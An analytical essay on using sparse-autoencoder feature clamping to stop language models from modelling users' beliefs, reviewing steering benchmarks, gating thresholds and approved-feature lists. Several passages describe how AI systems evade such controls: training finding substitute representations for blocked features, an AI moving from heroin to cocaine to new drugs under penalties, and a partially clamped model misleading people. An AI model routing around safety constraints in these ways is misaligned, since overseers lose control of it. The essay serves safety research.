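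Counting explicit mentions of beliefs is not enough to measure the effect of clamping belief features. A clamped model may stop writing "you seem to think the shop is open" but still produce replies that suit a customer who thinks so.

### How SAE steering compares with other methods

Doubts about SAE features as a means of control come largely from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

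score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with full marks for fluency and instruction but only 1 for the concept scores 1.5. If the concept is missing altogether, the score is zero. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any other method.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels caused much of this. They replaced labels written by language models with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and tested how well that share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches and dropped features that had little effect on the model's output.

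Jørgensen and Hansen then clamped each feature to the high positive value that worked best for it. On several forums the scores came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Prompting scored higher overall, but clamping scored nearly as high on the concept grade alone, so most of the remaining difference lay in how well the steered model wrote and followed instructions. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

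Better labels were only part of the explanation. Even with the original labels, the features the researchers' method had selected steered better than randomly chosen ones, so some features are more effective than others.

Prompting's advantage over feature steering in AxBench matters less for a ban on mind-modelling, because an instruction to ignore what users believe leaves the ability in place, and the model may need that ability to recognise what it should ignore. A more important limitation is that AxBench tests adding a concept rather than removing one. A feature that makes a model talk about baseball when clamped high may do very little when clamped to zero, because other features also represent the topic. The labelling method also depends on tagged examples, which are scarce for beliefs.

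Choosing features that are easy to understand helps steering only modestly. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how well a language model could describe their features with how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word, which improved steering by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. A list of clearly labelled belief features might therefore leave out some of the most influential ones.

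The side effects of steering are partly predictable. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature changed the output consistently across texts and how many other features it disturbed in a later layer. Duan then tried to predict both measurements from properties calculated without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours' or how strongly the feature directly affects the output words.

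These properties predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or usual strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that Duan's method rated as clean disturbed about 26% fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those it rated as messy, but they were not significantly more consistent. In GPT-2 the clean features were better on both measures, while in Gemma-2-2B the benefit was small. The most useful property also differed between models, so an engineer would have to refit the prediction for each one.

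A prediction of this kind is most useful to someone who can choose among features. An engineer who wants a model to mention baseball can pick whichever baseball feature disturbs other features least. A ban on mind-modelling allows no such choice, because every feature that represents a belief has to be clamped, however many others it disturbs. An engineer could still use the prediction to identify which of those features are likely to cause trouble. But Duan steered with one feature at a time, at low strength and on a single token, and the prediction has not been tested on a clamp that holds down hundreds of features throughout a conversation.

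## Arguments about why people are harder to exclude than a body of facts

Clamping has worked best on hazardous biology, which suits the method unusually well. Few ordinary texts discuss viral vectors, ordinary training seldom rewards a model for knowing about them, and a model can follow instructions without that knowledge. Reasoning about people differs on all three points, though how much this matters depends on what a ban on such reasoning has to achieve.

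### A retain set full of people

Muhamed and colleagues calibrated their guardrail's gate so that 5% of the Wikipedia articles in the retain set would trigger it. Hardly any articles in that set are about bioweapons, so the threshold separates them well from dangerous biology. It would probably separate them less well from text that involves modelling minds, because an article on a battle describes what the generals planned and what they wrongly believed about the enemy, and articles about films, elections and lawsuits are full of people's aims too.

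Such a retain set would spoil the choice of features as well as the threshold. A general feature for intention would be active on both the forget set and the retain set, so the guardrail's selection would discard it and keep features specific to the forget set. If the forget set consisted of false-belief stories, those might be features for objects in the stories, such as bowls and drawers.

Suppose the engineer finds good features anyway, and 60% of requests to a general assistant involve somebody's intentions. If the retain set has the same mix, the gate triggers on about 5% of requests. Even if all of those involve intentions, the gate triggers on only 5/60, or about 8%, of the requests it should. The table compares this case with two others, using invented shares.

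| Unwanted topic | Share of requests | Most that a gate triggering on 5% can catch | Requests it must flag to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, general assistant | 0.1% | 100% | at least 0.09% |
| People's intentions, technical system | 2% | 100% | at least 1.8% |
| People's intentions, general assistant | 60% | 8% | at least 54% |

The engineer could instead calibrate the gate on text without people in it, such as tables of chemical data. The gate might then turn on the clamp for every request that involves intentions and 5% of the rest, or 62% of all requests. A clamp as strong as the guardrail's would probably ruin many of the answers to those requests.

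The guardrail can sometimes work even when the forget and retain sets overlap. In another of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, both sets were BBC news articles drawn from the same distribution. With a looser gate, which 10% of the retain texts would trigger, the guardrail lowered the score for knowledge of the forget articles from 29.51 to 0.44, and the score for the retain articles only from 26.78 to 25.65. However, each article belonged entirely to one set, whereas a single sentence can combine a chemistry question with a social aim, as when someone asks how to descale a kettle before their mother-in-law visits.

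The subject of people also has no clear boundary. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge safety researchers to do more work on AI that does not model people, but acknowledge that such models are hard to avoid. Designing a transit system involves knowing something about the people who will use it. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

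A narrower ban would avoid much of this difficulty. In a system that only designs proteins or proves theorems, few inputs would involve anyone's intentions, as in the second row of the table. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training such a system in computer-generated virtual worlds, which they think would make it much less likely to develop models of people than training it on human text and video. For a narrow technical system, choosing the training data may achieve more than clamping features afterwards.

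The ban could also cover only detailed models of particular people. Some of these are already stored outside the language model. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant with a second model that analyses the user. It stores past sessions, an analysis of each session and an overall profile in an external database, which a developer could delete without clamping any features. But the assistant could still infer a good deal about a user within one long conversation, and a clamp would have to prevent that.

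### Substitutes for a banned representation

Yudkowsky uses the term "epistemic exclusion" for a design that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality. His example in LessWrong's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) is an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of somebody's basement. He expected simple versions to fail because most facts are connected to many others, so the AI would construct something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but played the same role. He also imagined a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime, and who might have to avoid adding up its digits, which shows that it is divisible by 3, and avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

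Language models may already have a substitute of this kind for beliefs. In the restaurant stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, the model inferred a character's beliefs by looking up what that character could see. Clamping features for belief might leave that lookup intact, and further training on stories would strengthen it.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. If an AI's best option is X and its designers penalise X, its next best option may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise this, and the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer the heroin. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough to find the next option.

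The argument assumes that the search continues after the designers block one result, that the possible results are too varied to list, and that nobody can specify exactly what the designers want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second assumption, because anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a programmer can define winning exactly.

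Training a language model under a feature penalty appears to meet all three. Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the loss, the model's state has thousands of dimensions that could represent a belief, and a list of SAE features only approximates the concept. The pressure to find a substitute also depends on how often training rewards the banned ability. If 60% of conversations involve intentions, about 19 in a batch of 32 would reward a substitute. If 0.1% involve hazardous biology, about 97% of batches of that size would contain none.

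BLOCK-EM's model developed a new route under this kind of pressure, and Thomas McGrath's essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), reports a similar failure. A model trained on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate learns both the maths and the voice. Removing the pirate features' directions from the training updates stops the model learning the voice at first, but it later learns another way to express the concept.

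McGrath also describes an intervention that kept working over billions of tokens of training. Goodfire used a probe for hallucinations, or invented facts, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training could not change the frozen copy's representations, so the model could earn more reward mainly by writing different text. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own states. This result is encouraging for someone who wants a model to write fewer manipulative replies, but it is weaker evidence that training could remove the ability to represent beliefs, because the model could keep that ability while its replies improved.

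Clamping a model whose weights stay fixed creates no pressure of this kind. The clamp may miss part of the concept, but no training process is pushing the model to use that part. Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, likewise thought the problem counted mainly against particular designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit goal while avoiding a list of forbidden options.

Fixed weights protect better in a chatbot that replies once than in an agent that keeps trying until a customer is satisfied, because the agent's repeated attempts amount to a search for what works. Developers might also supply a substitute for the clamped features. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) have an agent explicitly reconstruct the user's mind by tracking what the user observes, believes, intends and does. A clamped model that followed such a procedure in writing might work out a belief step by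 step. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did something similar when a prompt led it through questions about nested beliefs.

The protection also weakens if the developer resumes training, as Muhamed and colleagues' guardrail did when the model was trained further on biology questions. That training rewarded knowledge of only one narrow subject, whereas training on ordinary conversations would reward many kinds of mind-modelling.

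### Following instructions without a model of the speaker

Even a ban that worked perfectly might make the model useless, because people rarely say everything they mean. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in a grid world of doors, keys and gems. In one scenario, a person walks left, stops beside a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" The gem in that direction is behind both the red door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys. An agent that took the request literally would bring only the red key and leave the person stuck.

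Of the 20 scenarios, eight have clear instructions, six leave out necessary information and six are ambiguous. The categories come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative. When a remark leaves something out or could mean two things, the listener uses the shared situation to work out what the speaker meant. The researchers chose the mix, so it does not show how often real instructions are unclear.

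Even programming can require an AI to model people, because programmers give vague instructions. Zhou and colleagues compared their assistant with an ordinary coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4 for both. On tasks with ambiguous instructions, the assistant solved 63.4% and the ordinary agent 51.9%. On tasks where a simulated user had personal preferences and a history of earlier sessions, the figures were 59.7% and 18.1%.

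The ordinary agent lacked the second model and its profile of the user, but it still had all of Claude's ability to understand people, so those gaps do not measure how much a clamp would hurt performance. The larger gap mainly shows how much it helps to know a particular user's habits. A clamped agent might score below 18.1%, because it would also have trouble interpreting the request itself.

Users could compensate by trying to write complete specifications. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that these are fragile, because people usually leave out something they care about. This is one reason researchers want AI systems to work out what a person means.

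In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an obedient AI needs to model people. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without making good predictions about the user. To avoid doing harm, for example, it would have to predict what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI asked to make a burrito could avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expected, without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought such an AI was plausibly much easier to build, though still hard.

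An AI that doesn't predict its users has to ask them. Christiano objected that it would need a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He proposed an AI that usually predicts the person's answer and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted that this could work "so long as nothing goes wrong", for instance if the AI correctly predicts the answers to the questions it skips. But predicting people's answers brings back the modelling that the ban was meant to exclude.

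The original proposal for a behaviorist genie permits a class of crude models of people rather than banning all of them. Arbital also mentions a possible exception that would let the AI have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant are less hopeful about a compromise. They argue that modelling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A partial clamp could leave a model that often misunderstands its orders but still knows enough about people to mislead them.

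### Banning features or permitting only approved ones

The idea of deleting a language model's knowledge of people is older than SAE clamping. Evan Hubinger suggested this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a 2021 post about a paper in which researchers altered individual facts by changing a few neurons. He wrote that the technique might ensure that an AI does not model humans if it could remove all the relevant knowledge. A commenter replied that this would require an exhaustive list of what the model must not know, and considered that a deal-breaker.

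Arbital's article on unblocked strategies recommends the reverse, a list of what is allowed. For an SAE with a set A of approved features, this would mean replacing the model's state with

h′ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i, summed over the features i in A

Keeping only a list of approved features removes everything else, including the reconstruction error. It removes even a belief feature that the engineer overlooks, which would keep working under a ban. Mistakes with an approved list therefore tend to make the model less capable instead of leaving it able to model minds.

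The loss of capability could be severe. The SAE that Muhamed and colleagues used has about 16,000 features, of which about 142 are active on an average token. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the features, and these were as common as the others and occurred independently, an average token would lose 1.4 active features. Only about 24% of tokens would keep all their active features. Dropping the reconstruction error would also harm the model.

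Absorption would cause further gaps. Reviewers might approve a feature for "the user wants something" that is inactive on refund requests because a more specific feature activates instead. They could leave most of the dictionary unclamped by applying the approved list only to features about people. But then they would have to identify all of those features, which is the same problem that makes a ban incomplete.

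A list of features is also a poor way to define a crude model of a person. Suppose reviewers approve 20 simple features, such as "in a hurry" and "worried about money". Each is harmless alone, but together they can describe about a million (2²⁰) kinds of customer. Allowing no more than three to be active at once would reduce this to 1,351, but the limit would apply to each token separately, so the model could still spread a detailed description of one customer over a whole conversation.

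Later layers could also compute a forbidden feature from approved ones. For example, they could work out where Tom will look from features for the bowl, the keys and his absence. Preventing this would probably require SAEs and approved lists at many layers, and each SAE and its list would discard more of the model's state.

The exception for programmers would be even harder to express. A feature for wanting something may be active no matter who wants it. If models connect people to their wants through order labels, as the model in the restaurant stories connected people to objects, a list could permit the features for wanting but could not restrict them to the programmer's wants.
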